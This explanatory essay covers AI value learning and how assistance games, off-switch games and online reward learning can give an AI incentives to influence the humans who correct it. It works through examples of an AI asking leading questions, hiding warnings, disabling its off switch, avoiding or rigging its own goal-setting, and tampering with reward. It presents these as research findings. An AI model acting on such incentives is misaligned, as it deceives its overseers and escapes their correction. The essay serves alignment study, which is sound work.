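# How an AI that learns human values can gain by influencing the humans it learns from

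## How an AI can treat human corrections as evidence

A value learner is an AI system that is uncertain what a person wants and updates its estimate from what that person says and does. The idea comes from AI alignment, which is research on building systems whose goals match those of the people they serve. The older approach is to write the goal as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and have the machine maximize its score. People are bad at writing such rules. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt it has collected and clean it up again.

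A value learner starts with many candidate reward functions and treats the human's behaviour as evidence about which one is hers. Her answers, her corrections and her attempts to switch the machine off all count as evidence, which gives the machine a reason to wait for her and to take a "stop" seriously. But because the machine acts on her responses, it can also gain by influencing them through which question it asks, when it asks, or what she sees beforehand. It can gain this way even if its only goal is to serve her.

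### What the learner computes

Suppose an assistant is tidying an office and could shred a cabinet of old files. It considers two reward functions. Either the human wants the space, and shredding is worth +10 to her, or she needs the files, and shredding is worth −10. Before she has said anything, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to the second. These probabilities are its prior.

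The assistant also needs a human model: an assumption about how likely each signal is, given what she wants. Say it expects her to call "stop" with probability 0.9 if she needs the files and 0.1 if she wants the space (people mishear, or panic). She calls "stop". Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the signal and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P(needs files | stop) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86

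Before she spoke, shredding had an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Now it is about −7.1. The assistant leaves the files alone because it now expects shredding to hurt her, without needing a separate rule to obey the word "stop".

What the assistant learns from a correction depends on its model of the human. If it assumed that she calls "stop" half the time whatever she wants, her call would not change the odds. If it swapped the 0.9 and the 0.1, it would take "stop" as encouragement, and the probability that she needs the files would fall to 0.07. Watching her for longer does not show which model is right. On AXRP (2020), a podcast about AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan pointed out that a person who pursues one reward function perfectly looks exactly like a person who pursues the opposite one as badly as possible. His guest, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, agreed,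 and added that a learner that fits behaviour with no further assumptions ends up with nonsense.

The usual further assumption is that people choose roughly in line with what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turn it into a recipe that covers very different kinds of signal. List the options the human had, translate each into something the machine could do, and assume that the probability of her picking an option rises exponentially with its reward. With an off switch she has two options. Pressing it amounts to choosing that the robot freeze where it is, and leaving it alone amounts to choosing that the robot finish. If freezing scores 0 and finishing scores U, then

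P(press) = 1 / (1 + exp(βU))

where β measures how reliably she picks what is better for her. With U at +10 or −10, a β of about 0.22 reproduces the 0.1 and 0.9 of the office example. The recipe even covers evidence that nobody meant to give: from shoes lined up at an entrance, a robot could infer that somebody cares about tidy shoes. Jeon and his co-authors also see a risk, which is that the machine may be wrong about what the options were. A person who could not reach the switch did not approve of anything by leaving it alone.

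Real people fall measurably short of "roughly rational". *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared several models of human behavior with people building houses in Minecraft. The two models that only sought reward predicted people's actions poorly and built far too fast, finishing about 96% of a house in five minutes, while the human subjects finished 42%. A model that combined planning with imitation of recorded players finished 44% and predicted people's actions much better.

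### The assistance game

A robot can learn by watching a person in the morning that she wants coffee, but we don't want the robot to want coffee for itself. In the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead give the robot a fixed objective, the human's reward, which the robot has to learn. Researchers now mostly call this setup an assistance game. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) follows a 2020 definition by Shah and colleagues, in which one human and one assistant share the same reward function, but only the human knows it.

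The game starts with a random state of the world and a random parameter θ, which determines the reward function. The human sees θ, but the assistant knows only the probability distribution it was drawn from. At each step, both act, the world changes, and both receive the same reward. In the original version, both also see the whole state of the world and each other's actions.

The assistant has a reason to learn from the human because they share a payoff. It does well only if the outcome is good according to θ, which it cannot see, but her behaviour depends on θ, so it can learn about θ from what she does. The rules of the game don't require it to learn or her to teach, but learning and teaching both increase the shared payoff.

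An example from the same paper shows how much a human can gain by teaching. She can make two office items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot can then make ninety paperclips, ninety staples, or fifty of each. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and her θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Acting for herself alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that treats this as an expert's choice, and that started with every θ equally likely, concludes that she favours staples and makes ninety of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she made one of each instead, she would lose 0.02, but a robot that took the mixture as a sign of near-indifference would make fifty of each, worth 50 to her. So she acts differently in front of a learner than she would alone, and a robot whose model of her ignores this will misjudge her.

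Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training chatbots, teaches a model to produce responses that people rate highly. In an assistance game, the model would instead treat a rating as evidence about what the person wants. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF rewards fooling the rater and does nothing to keep a model uncertain about its user's goals, whereas an assistance game removes the incentive to deceive because the payoff depends on the true reward. This last claim is too strong, because Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that perfectly shares the human's goals must sometimes give her a less informative view of the world.

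An AI can learn from corrections in at least one fairly rich setting. The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained faces more than 10^400 possible houses and cannot see which one the human has in mind. When it builds the walls too high and she breaks one block off the top, it infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks. People who built with it rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. The study did not look for unwelcome influence on the builder. To make learning easier, the team also tried rewarding one version of the assistant only for its own moves. They warn in a footnote that such an assistant may have an incentive to keep the human from acting so that it can act in her place.

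In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues present what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games repeated many times, where the assistant observes only the human's actions.

### The off-switch game

Deference means waiting for the human's decision when the assistant could act without it. The smallest model of it is the subject of another paper from the same Berkeley group, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. The assistant moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, in which case she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Here are the payoffs for the office example:

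| Assistant's move | She wants the space (0.6) | She needs the files (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who always decides correctly | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting beats the next best move by 4. "The Off-Switch Game" proves the general result: with a human who always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the assistant gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The reasoning is the same as in the theorem that free information never hurts a single decision-maker. Uncertainty alone would not give the assistant a reason to wait, because an agent that can't learn more about its reward function can replace its uncertainty with the average, which here is 2, and shred.

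Now let her err with probability e in either direction. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Deferring to her is worth 5 at e = 0.1. At e = 0.4 it is worth 2, the same as acting without her, and beyond that point the assistant bypasses her. At e = 0.5 her choices are random, so her press carries no information. The paper's example of an unreliable human is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

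The assistant's confidence matters as much as her competence. If it becomes certain that shredding is good, waiting is worth 10(1 − e) against 10 for acting, and the smallest chance of error on her side is enough to tip it into bypassing her. (The two may also know different things about the world, a complication that the basic game leaves out.) For an assistant whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from waiting, Δ, in closed form:

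Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the probability that she allows the action rises with its value to her, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The gain is larger when the assistant is more uncertain and when the human's decisions track the stakes, and smaller when the best guess is stronger. Designers cannot simply increase the uncertainty, because an assistant that is less confident than its evidence warrants produces less value. In the paper's simulations, this loss grows with the number of actions the assistant can choose among.

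The argument also assumes, as the authors note, that her press is the only source of information about what she wants. Suppose the assistant could consult old records that reveal her wishes with an error rate of 0.05, while she errs at a rate of 0.1. Acting on the records is worth 5.5 and waiting for her is worth 5. If the two kinds of error are independent, then once the assistant has read the records, neither a "go" nor a "stop" from her would change which move is better. The assistant then does best to disable the switch, read the records and decide by itself.

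### Changing the evidence and changing the decision

All of these calculations take e as given. But the value of waiting depends on what the human will say, and an assistant that acts in the same world as her can affect that in two ways.

One route is through the evidence, which shapes what the assistant will come to believe. Suppose it asks, "You don't need these old things, do you?", in a way that gets a "go" from her whether or not she wants them shredded. If the assistant's model of her accounts for the phrasing, it learns nothing from the answer. Its probability stays at 0.6, shredding is still worth 2, and it gives up the 5 that an honest question would have brought. If its model doesn't account for the phrasing, the "go" raises its probability to 0.93, and it expects 8.6 from an action that is still worth 2. If it also plans by those inflated estimates, the leading question looks like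 its best move. Its learning process is then riggable, meaning that its own actions can shift the conclusion it expects to reach.

The assistant can also gain by influencing her decision, even if its beliefs about what she wants stay the same. Suppose a warning lamp on the shredder flashes on every job and startles her into stopping 30% of the good ones, while she still stops all the bad ones. Waiting for her decision is then worth 0.6 × 10 × 0.7 = 4.2. If the assistant tapes over the lamp, waiting is worth 6. With these numbers the tape benefits her too, which makes the case awkward. The example is close to a result of Emmons and colleagues: if a human who chooses noisily makes more mistakes when she has full information, the assistant may do best to suppress some of it. But an assistant that is wrong about how she reacts to the lamp has the same reason to cover it, and she then has one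 fewer way to notice the error.

Pressing an AI assistant's off switch gives it evidence about what humans want and also stops it. The assistant can learn fully from that evidence and still have reasons to prefer that nobody ever presses the switch.

### Incentive, instrumental goal and manipulation

An instrumental goal is something an agent would bring about because it raises the agent's expected reward, whether or not anyone asked for it. Staying switched on is the standard example, since a robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is off. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, similarly say that an AI system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a causal diagram. If a path leads from the system's action to its reward through a feature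 of the human, such as her mood or her answer, the system has an incentive to control that feature.

This covers a great deal of harmless influence. A program that picks the order of a pupil's maths exercises has an incentive to change her beliefs, and would be useless without it. Manipulation is narrower and has no agreed definition. Carroll and colleagues describe it along four dimensions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. By intent they mean that the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour serves some objective, and they explicitly make no claim about minds. Covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and accepts it, and from coercion, where the person knows about it but does not accept it. They count deception, in which one party sets out to make another believe something false, as a special case of manipulation,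 because a manipulator can also use true statements.

The taped lamp shows how hard it is to draw these lines. There is an incentive, and the taping is covert if nobody tells her about it. Whether it harms her depends on the comparison. She is better off than if she had stopped jobs by mistake, but she has lost something compared with knowing what the machine is doing.

A system with an incentive to influence people may not act on it. The calculations above describe an agent that finds and takes the best available action. Carroll and colleagues note that a trained system may miss that action because of limited data, too little training, low capacity, or a training process that settles on another behaviour that scores nearly as well. A language model can also learn to manipulate by imitating manipulative text, without any reward for influencing people. Still, Carroll and colleagues expect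 a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from training incentives. A system's power also matters, because one that can barely affect people gains little by trying.

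## Learning rules that let the agent choose its own goal

In the office example, the leading question helped the assistant only because its learning rule counted every "go" the same, however the assistant had obtained it. Many rules for learning a goal have this weakness. An agent that acts while still learning affects the experience it learns from, so it may be able to steer itself towards a goal that is easy to satisfy.

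The proposal to let machines learn their goals predates the assistance game. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) expected that agents built to maximize a reward signal would often pursue goals that conflict with people's. He proposed agents that could learn any reward function, provided that their designers specify what counts as evidence about it. Most of the difficulty is in specifying that evidence well, because the agent can manufacture evidence if the designers are careless.

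### Cake or death

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) uses a thought experiment based on an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent does not know whether it should bake cakes for people or kill people, and gives each goal a probability of 0.5. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it earns one point for each cake or death that serves the correct goal. It can also ask which goal is correct before acting, and the answer will settle the question.

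The agent should prefer to ask. Half the time it hears "cake" and earns 1, and half the time it hears "death" and earns 3, for an average of 2. If it does not ask, its best move is to cause three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. But suppose the agent judges its later actions by the values it holds now. Baking a cake after hearing "cake" then counts for 0.5 and causing three deaths after hearing "death" counts for 1.5, so asking is worth only 1 on average. The agent therefore kills three people without asking. Armstrong traces the mistake to a common formula that weights each goal by its probability given what the agent knows today. The right weight is the goal's probability in the world where the agent ends up, including the answer it got there. He calls the error obvious in this toy model but easy to make without noticing.

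Correcting the formula does not remove the problem. Suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake and get a reward of 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay split, it causes three deaths, and it gets 1.5 by those split values, so it avoids asking. Although it can predict the answer, its learning rule changes its goal only when it receives an answer. If cakes were the easier option, say three cakes against one death, the same agent would give up some reward to receive the answer "cake". Armstrong mentions several ways it could arrange this, such as asking when the respondent is tired, or taking over the communication channel and supplying the answers itself.

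Ordinary beliefs are immune to this. If you know that you will be convinced of rain tomorrow, you should be convinced today, and more generally the average of your possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must equal your present belief. This is known as conservation of expected evidence. Armstrong proposes the same law for goals, under the name "conservation of expected ethics":

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)), for every goal u and every action a

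Here C(u) means that u is the correct goal. Asking may still change the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the agent must consider the two outcomes equally likely.

Even this is not enough, as Armstrong shows by changing the example. The agent now knows that it can make three of one thing and one of the other, and that it will find out which is which before it has to choose. It plans to make whichever is easy, which has an expected value of 1.5. Then a reliable source offers to tell it that the right goal is the hard one. If it heard this, the agent would make one of the hard thing, which is worth 1, so it would rather not hear it. The message is symmetric between cake and death, so the probability of each stays at 0.5 and the agent still obeys the law. But the message lowers the probability that cake is right given that cake is easy from 0.5 to 0. Armstrong therefore requires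 the law to hold conditional on any fact. He admits that he does not know how to design an agent that satisfies this, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

### What counts as a learning process

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these puzzles into a general theory. "Online" means that the agent learns its goal and pursues it at the same time, with no separate training stage. The agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each. The full record of actions and observations is a complete history, h. Here each reward function R scores complete histories, and a learning process ρ is any rule that assigns a probability to each reward function given a complete history:

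P(R | h, ρ)

Almost anything meets this definition of a learning process, including procedures that nobody would call learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post that introduces the paper, gives the example of an AI trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death. The AI could write "cake" or "death" on the ground, whichever is easier to deliver, and then take the writing as the truth.

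The AI could also work out which guard is truthful and accept that guard's answer once it is sure. But this rule lets the AI influence what it learns. Suppose it is almost sure that the red guard is truthful and will say "cake", and death is easier to deliver. Its best move is then to walk away before it is sure, or to gain control of the guard and force the other answer. A cruder rule avoids this by having the AI immediately ask one of the guards at random and treat the answer as the truth. The AI may ask the liar and learn the wrong thing, but it has not influenced the answer.

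Given a learning process, the agent picks the policy π, its rule for choosing actions, that maximizes

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

ξ is the agent's prior over environments, meaning the ways the world might respond to its actions. The reward function scores the history h, but h also determines which reward function is used. The agent can therefore raise V either by doing better at a goal or by acquiring a goal that gives higher rewards, and the sum does not distinguish between the two.

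### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

In a well-behaved process, facts about the world settle the goal and the agent only discovers them. Write μ for an environment, and let η be a rule that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment. The process ρ is uninfluenceable if some η exists such that, for every R and every complete history,

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

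On the right-hand side, the history affects only the agent's belief about which environment it is in. The agent's actions can change how much it learns about its environment, but not which environment that is. The Bayesian learner in an assistance game has this form when its model of the human is correct, because the game fixes θ before anyone acts.

A weaker condition concerns only averages. One can average reward functions as one averages numbers: an even mixture of two goals pays half of what each would pay. After a complete history, the agent's average reward function is

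e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

Now stop at some earlier point, write k for the part of the history that has already happened, and forecast where this average will end up:

Σ_h P(h | k, π, ξ) e(h)

The process is unriggable if, from every starting point k, this forecast is the same for every policy π, and riggable otherwise.

Every uninfluenceable learning process is also unriggable. In an uninfluenceable process, the agent's actions affect the goal it learns only by changing its beliefs about the environment. A Bayesian agent's expected future belief about the environment equals its current belief, whatever it plans to do, so its actions can't change which goal it expects to learn either.

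Unriggability also gives the agent a definite average goal before the end of the history. Since the forecast does not depend on the plan, one can compute it at any point k and simply call it e(k). Then, for any next action a,

e(k) = Σ_o P(o | k, a, ξ) e(k, a, o)

where o runs over the observations that might follow. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale: the expected value after the next step always equals the value now. A gambler's money in a fair game behaves the same way. She can bet high and make it swing widely, or leave the table and keep it constant, but no way of betting raises its expected amount. An agent with an unriggable process can likewise ask a question and swap an even mixture of goals for a definite one, or decline to ask and keep the mixture. On average, it cannot make either goal more likely.

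### A child asks for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues use the running example of a child, standing in for the AI assistant, who is choosing between two careers. The child can ask either its mother or its father, but not both, and treats the answer as final. If the answer is "banker", the child adopts a reward function that gives a reward of 10. If it is "doctor", the child adopts one that gives a reward of 1, because it is harder to do well as a doctor. The learning rule stays the same throughout, and whether the child can abuse it depends entirely on what the child expects the parents to say.

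Suppose the child knows that the parents agree, and thinks they are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The process is then uninfluenceable, because the parents' answer is already fixed and either parent will reveal it. The expected reward is 5.5 whichever parent the child asks.

Suppose instead that the parents make up their minds independently, so that each of the four combinations of answers has probability 1/4. Whichever parent the child asks, "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely, so the forecast is an even mixture of the two goals and the process is unriggable. But the child still influences the outcome. Consider the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking while this world is still possible, so if the process were uninfluenceable, η would have to give banking probability 1 in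 this world. Likewise, a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of medicine, so η would have to give medicine probability 1 in the same world. No η can do both, so the process is influenceable. When the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask decides the goal. The process is unriggable only because the child can't tell in advance which parent will give which answer.

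Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother now guarantees a goal worth 10, while asking the father guarantees a goal worth 1. The process is riggable, and Armstrong and colleagues say it is hardly a learning process at all, since the child picks a career by picking a parent. They give a software example in which an algorithm is supposed to ask a user for a secret password but has a reason to tell the user the password, because a correct entry indirectly earns the algorithm reward.

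Choosing the easier career might look harmless, or even sensible. A small change shows what is wrong with it. Let asking the mother cost 1, whichever career turns out to be right:

| Whom the child asks | Reward if banking is the goal | Reward if medicine is the goal | Goal the child adopts | Reward the child ends up counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banking | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Medicine | 1 |

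Asking the father is better by 1 whether the goal is banking or medicine. The child still asks the mother, because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. One policy does so relative to another when every outcome it can lead to is worse than every outcome the other can lead to, according to every reward function the process might select. A person who wanted the right career and was only unsure which one it was would never do this, but the child gives up reward to change which career is the goal.

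### Losing at chess on purpose

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads an optimal agent to sacrifice reward with certainty. They describe this as "a mild positive", and their next example shows why it is only mild.

An agent is about to play chess, and a coin flip decides its colour. On heads it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. On tails it plays black and gets a reward of 1 if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can press a button that swaps the goals but not the colours, so that when it plays white, it is rewarded if black wins.

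The process is unriggable, since "White should win" has probability 1/2 whether or not the agent presses the button. The agent still gains by pressing, because losing a game of chess deliberately is much easier than winning one. If it wins 30% of its games against a strong opponent and can lose whenever it likes, pressing raises its expected reward from 0.3 to about 1. It then plays every game to lose, the reverse of what the designers wanted. It never sacrifices reward with certainty, but only because the two goals are exact opposites, so no outcome could be better for both.

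The averages don't show this, for the same reason they didn't show the message about the hard goal in the cake example. Pressing the button leaves the overall probability of "white should win" unchanged, but lowers the probability conditional on the agent playing white from 1 to 0. Armstrong's stricter 2015 law, which has to hold conditional on any fact, would rule out pressing the button, but the 2020 paper's definition of unriggable does not.

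### Two theorems

According to Theorem 4 of the 2020 paper, for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable process, over a large enough set of environments, with the same predictions about what the agent will observe and the same average reward function after every history. The value of a policy depends only on those two things, so the two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour.

The theorem holds because there is so much freedom in choosing η. An uninfluenceable process needs a reward function for each environment, and there are usually far more possible environments than histories. Unriggability removes the only obstacle to fitting the one to the other. For the child with the independent parents, a suitable η goes like this:

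- If both parents would say "banker", the goal is 3/2 of banking minus 1/2 of medicine.
- If both would say "doctor", it is 3/2 of medicine minus 1/2 of banking.
- If they would disagree, it is half of each.

A child who hears "banker" from the mother knows that the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the goals for these two cases is exactly the banking reward function, as the original rule requires. But nobody would have chosen these goals. In the world where both parents recommend banking, the child's goal gives negative reward for success in medicine.

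The construction sometimes needs impossible environments. Suppose that the parents write down their answers, the child chooses whose answer counts, and the child then sees both answers. The child now knows exactly which world it is in, so the contradiction from the independent parents returns. Armstrong and colleagues avoid it by adding twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Each of the sixteen environments gets probability 1/16, and the impossible ones balance each other so that the overall predictions stay correct.

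I think the chess game is another reason not to take much comfort from the equivalence. The learning process in that game is unriggable, so by the theorem some uninfluenceable process gives an agent the same reason to press the button and lose. The prior of that uninfluenceable process includes worlds in which the coin would land differently depending on whether the agent presses. The definition of uninfluenceable requires only that some η exists, so η may have nothing to do with what people want, and the environments may be ones that nobody believes in.

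A reader commenting on *Learning and manipulating learning* raises a related objection with a simpler case. The reward function measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles, and the learning process is certain to select this function whatever happens. The agent cannot change its goal, so the process is unriggable and, by the definition above, uninfluenceable. The agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with drugs that make her smile. The objection is correct, though it does not refute the theorems. Uninfluenceability prevents the agent from influencing which goal is chosen, but if that goal depends on a person's state of mind, the person needs some other protection.

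Theorem 7 is more alarming. It shows that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling leaves the learning rule unchanged and alters only the rewards that the selected functions assign, in a way that preserves averages.

Any riggable process can, after some relabeling of the goals, lead the agent to choose an action that is worse under every goal. Suppose that at some point in the history two actions, left and right, lead to different expected goals. The goals can be relabeled so that each gives exactly 1 less reward for going left than for going right. Their levels can also be set so that the goal expected after left gives 1 for going left, and the goal expected after right gives 0 for going right. The agent compares 1 with 0 and goes left, although right would have given 1 more under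 every goal. The child who gives up reward to ask the mother is an example of this.

To prove the other direction, suppose that one policy beats another with certainty. For each reward function, there is then a threshold that every outcome of the better policy exceeds and every outcome of the worse policy falls below. The threshold for a mixture of reward functions is the same mixture of their thresholds. If the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same expected mixture, and so to the same expected threshold. The better policy scores above it and the worse one below it, so an agent that maximizes value would not choose the worse one. Relabelling can't make an unriggable process riggable, so this still holds after any relabelling.

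A riggable process may cause no loss with its current payoffs. In the version of the career example where asking is free, the child takes no certain loss. But the theorem shows that with some other payoffs, the same learning rule would lead the child to give something up for a worse result.

### The child in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also tested whether a simple learning algorithm would find these policies by trial and error. They placed an agent on a four-by-three grid, with the father one square to its west and the mother two squares to its east. A pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, is directly north of the agent, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is directly south. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward under either goal, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall. The first parent the agent visits fixes its goal. If it visits neither,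 its goal stays an even mixture of the banker's and the doctor's.

They trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent gradually estimates how much reward each action leads to in each situation. They ran every set-up 1,000 times. For comparison, they trained a counterfactual agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would have said if the agent had walked straight to her. They treated the mother's answer as correct throughout.

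| What the agent expects the parents to say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its reward by its own count | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Four combinations, equally likely | Ask the father, then obey him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
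| Both the same, unknown which | Ask the father, then obey him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Even when the agent knows that the mother will say "banker", it walks over to hear her say it and then walks back, because the learning rule gives "banker" full weight only if her actual answer appears in the history. The trip takes five turns where one would do, which is a waste under either goal.

When both parents would say "doctor", the same feature of the rule makes the agent avoid asking them. If it asked the father, its best option would be the stethoscope, for a reward of 0.7. If it asks nobody, half of its goal remains "banker", and it values the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. So it goes straight for the money, which earns −0.1 under the goal that both parents would have given it. This is the most worrying of the four results, because the agent already has all the information it needs to do the right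 thing, and its best plan is to avoid asking so that the parents' answer doesn't set its goal.

When the four combinations are equally likely, the process is unriggable, and the problem is milder. The agent asks the father because he is nearer, and it expects to earn 5.2, the average of 9.7 and 0.7. But half of the time the parents disagree, and the agent then fetches the wrong object and earns −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. The size of this loss depends on the stipulation that the mother is right. If the father's answer were as good as hers, asking the nearer parent would be sensible, and the counterfactual agent would be wasting two turns. A designer can use the formal definitions to show that the agent's choice affects its goal, but still has to decide whose answer should count.

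These experiments are tiny. The agent has 36 possible states (twelve squares and three conditions of its goal), the parents never change their minds, and the designers built the opportunity for rigging into the rule. The runs show that ordinary trial and error finds the manipulative policies when the rule allows rigging. A gridworld can't show how often real training set-ups contain such a rule.

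### Repairing a rule, and changing it later

Armstrong and colleagues make a riggable learning process unriggable by choosing a default policy and adding a correction to the agent's reward functions after each action. The correction cancels whatever shift in the expected goal the action would have caused. But the corrected goals can lie outside the range of the originals. In their example, one action fixes the goal as R, and another lets an observation pick between R and a rival R′ with equal probability. If the default is to fix R, the corrected agent that takes the other action ends up with either an even mixture of R and R′ or 3/2 of R minus 1/2 of R′. The second of these goals penalizes R′, even though nobody proposed a goal that does so.

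A rule that is uninfluenceable from the start is better but hard to design. If the rule is "ask a parent", the designers have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough that forcing an answer out of the mother does not count, a problem Armstrong and colleagues consider far beyond their scope. The designers also have to get the rule right in advance, because a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, according to the paper. In the career example, if the parents can revise the rule after watching what the child does, the child's final goal depends on their reactions, which the child can affect.

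This result is awkward for anyone who hoped to correct a learning rule as they found its faults, which is the natural way to build something nobody knows how to specify. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" and easier to specify and modify, but they leave open whether any exist. Until someone finds one, a designer who keeps the power to fix the rule also gives the agent something to gain by influencing whoever would fix it.

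## What a learner with a correct model of the human still wants from her

An assistant that could rig its own learning would gain by learning whichever goal yields the most reward. An assistant in an assistance game has no reason to do this if its model of the human is correct, because learning the wrong thing lowers its reward. But its actions still affect what she says, and it may have other reasons to influence her.

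### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows which parts of a decision problem affect which others. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow from something to a decision means the agent knows that thing when it decides.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward when the user clicks. The posts affect her clicks both directly and by changing her opinions. To isolate the effect of her opinions, one can imagine her seeing the usual posts while holding the opinions that different posts would have given her. If she would then click more often, the system can raise its reward by changing her opinions.

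Two rules for reading such diagrams are enough here, both from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), which studies agents that interfere with the process that rewards them. First, an agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Second, if every chain from that thing to a reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can gain only by making the thing more informative.

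A learner with a correct model of the human uses her behavior as you would use a thermometer to decide whether to wear a coat. You gain nothing by jamming the needle at 20 degrees, but you may gain by repairing the thermometer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) states formally that if a variable is useful only as information, setting it to a fixed value never helps, but controlling it can.

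A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

### The direct learner

Everitt and colleagues call an agent a direct learner if it pursues the intended reward function itself and treats what the human tells it as evidence about that function. In the diagram, each reward depends on the state of the world and on the intended reward function, which the agent never sees. The human's data also depend on that function. No arrow leads into the function, so the agent cannot change it.

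To choose a plan, the direct learner simulates possible futures, including the data that the human would provide. It scores each future by the reward it would expect given everything it would have learned by the end. Everitt and colleagues warn against scoring every future with a reward function estimated only from the data so far. An agent that did this would plan as if it would never learn anything more, much like the agent in the cake-or-death example that judged its later actions by its present values.

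Suppose an assistant has a plan that the human wants with probability 0.5. Carrying it out is worth +10 to her if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. By the assistant's present estimate the plan is worth 0, so if it took the shortcut it would see no point in asking her. The direct learner foresees that her answer will change its estimate, and it can choose between two ways of asking:

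- To a neutral question, she says yes with probability 0.9 if she wants the plan and 0.1 if she doesn't.
- To a leading question, she says yes with probability 1 if she wants the plan and 0.8 if she doesn't.

She answers yes to the neutral question half of the time. A yes raises the probability that she wants the plan to 0.9, which makes the plan worth 8, and after a no the assistant does nothing, so the neutral question is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4. She answers yes to the leading question 90% of the time, but this yes raises the probability only to 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56. That makes the plan worth about 1.1 and the leading question worth 0.9 × 1.1 ≈ 1. With these stakes and even odds, any yes-or-no question is worth 5 times the difference between the probability that she says yes if she wants the plan and the probability that she says yes if she doesn't. A direct learner that knows how she answers will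 therefore ask the neutral question.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the same behaviour with a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function starts out rewarding rocks. The agent can correct the reward function by visiting the user, or change it directly by stepping on some tiles. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent uses the tiles to make both objects valuable and then collects both. A direct learner goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that she wants diamonds, and collects those. It would ignore data from a source it knew to be untrustworthy.

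### Three assumptions and one remaining goal

The direct learner's good behaviour depends on three assumptions, each of which says that some arrow is missing from the diagram:

- The data are private to the agent, so they affect the world only through what the agent does with them.
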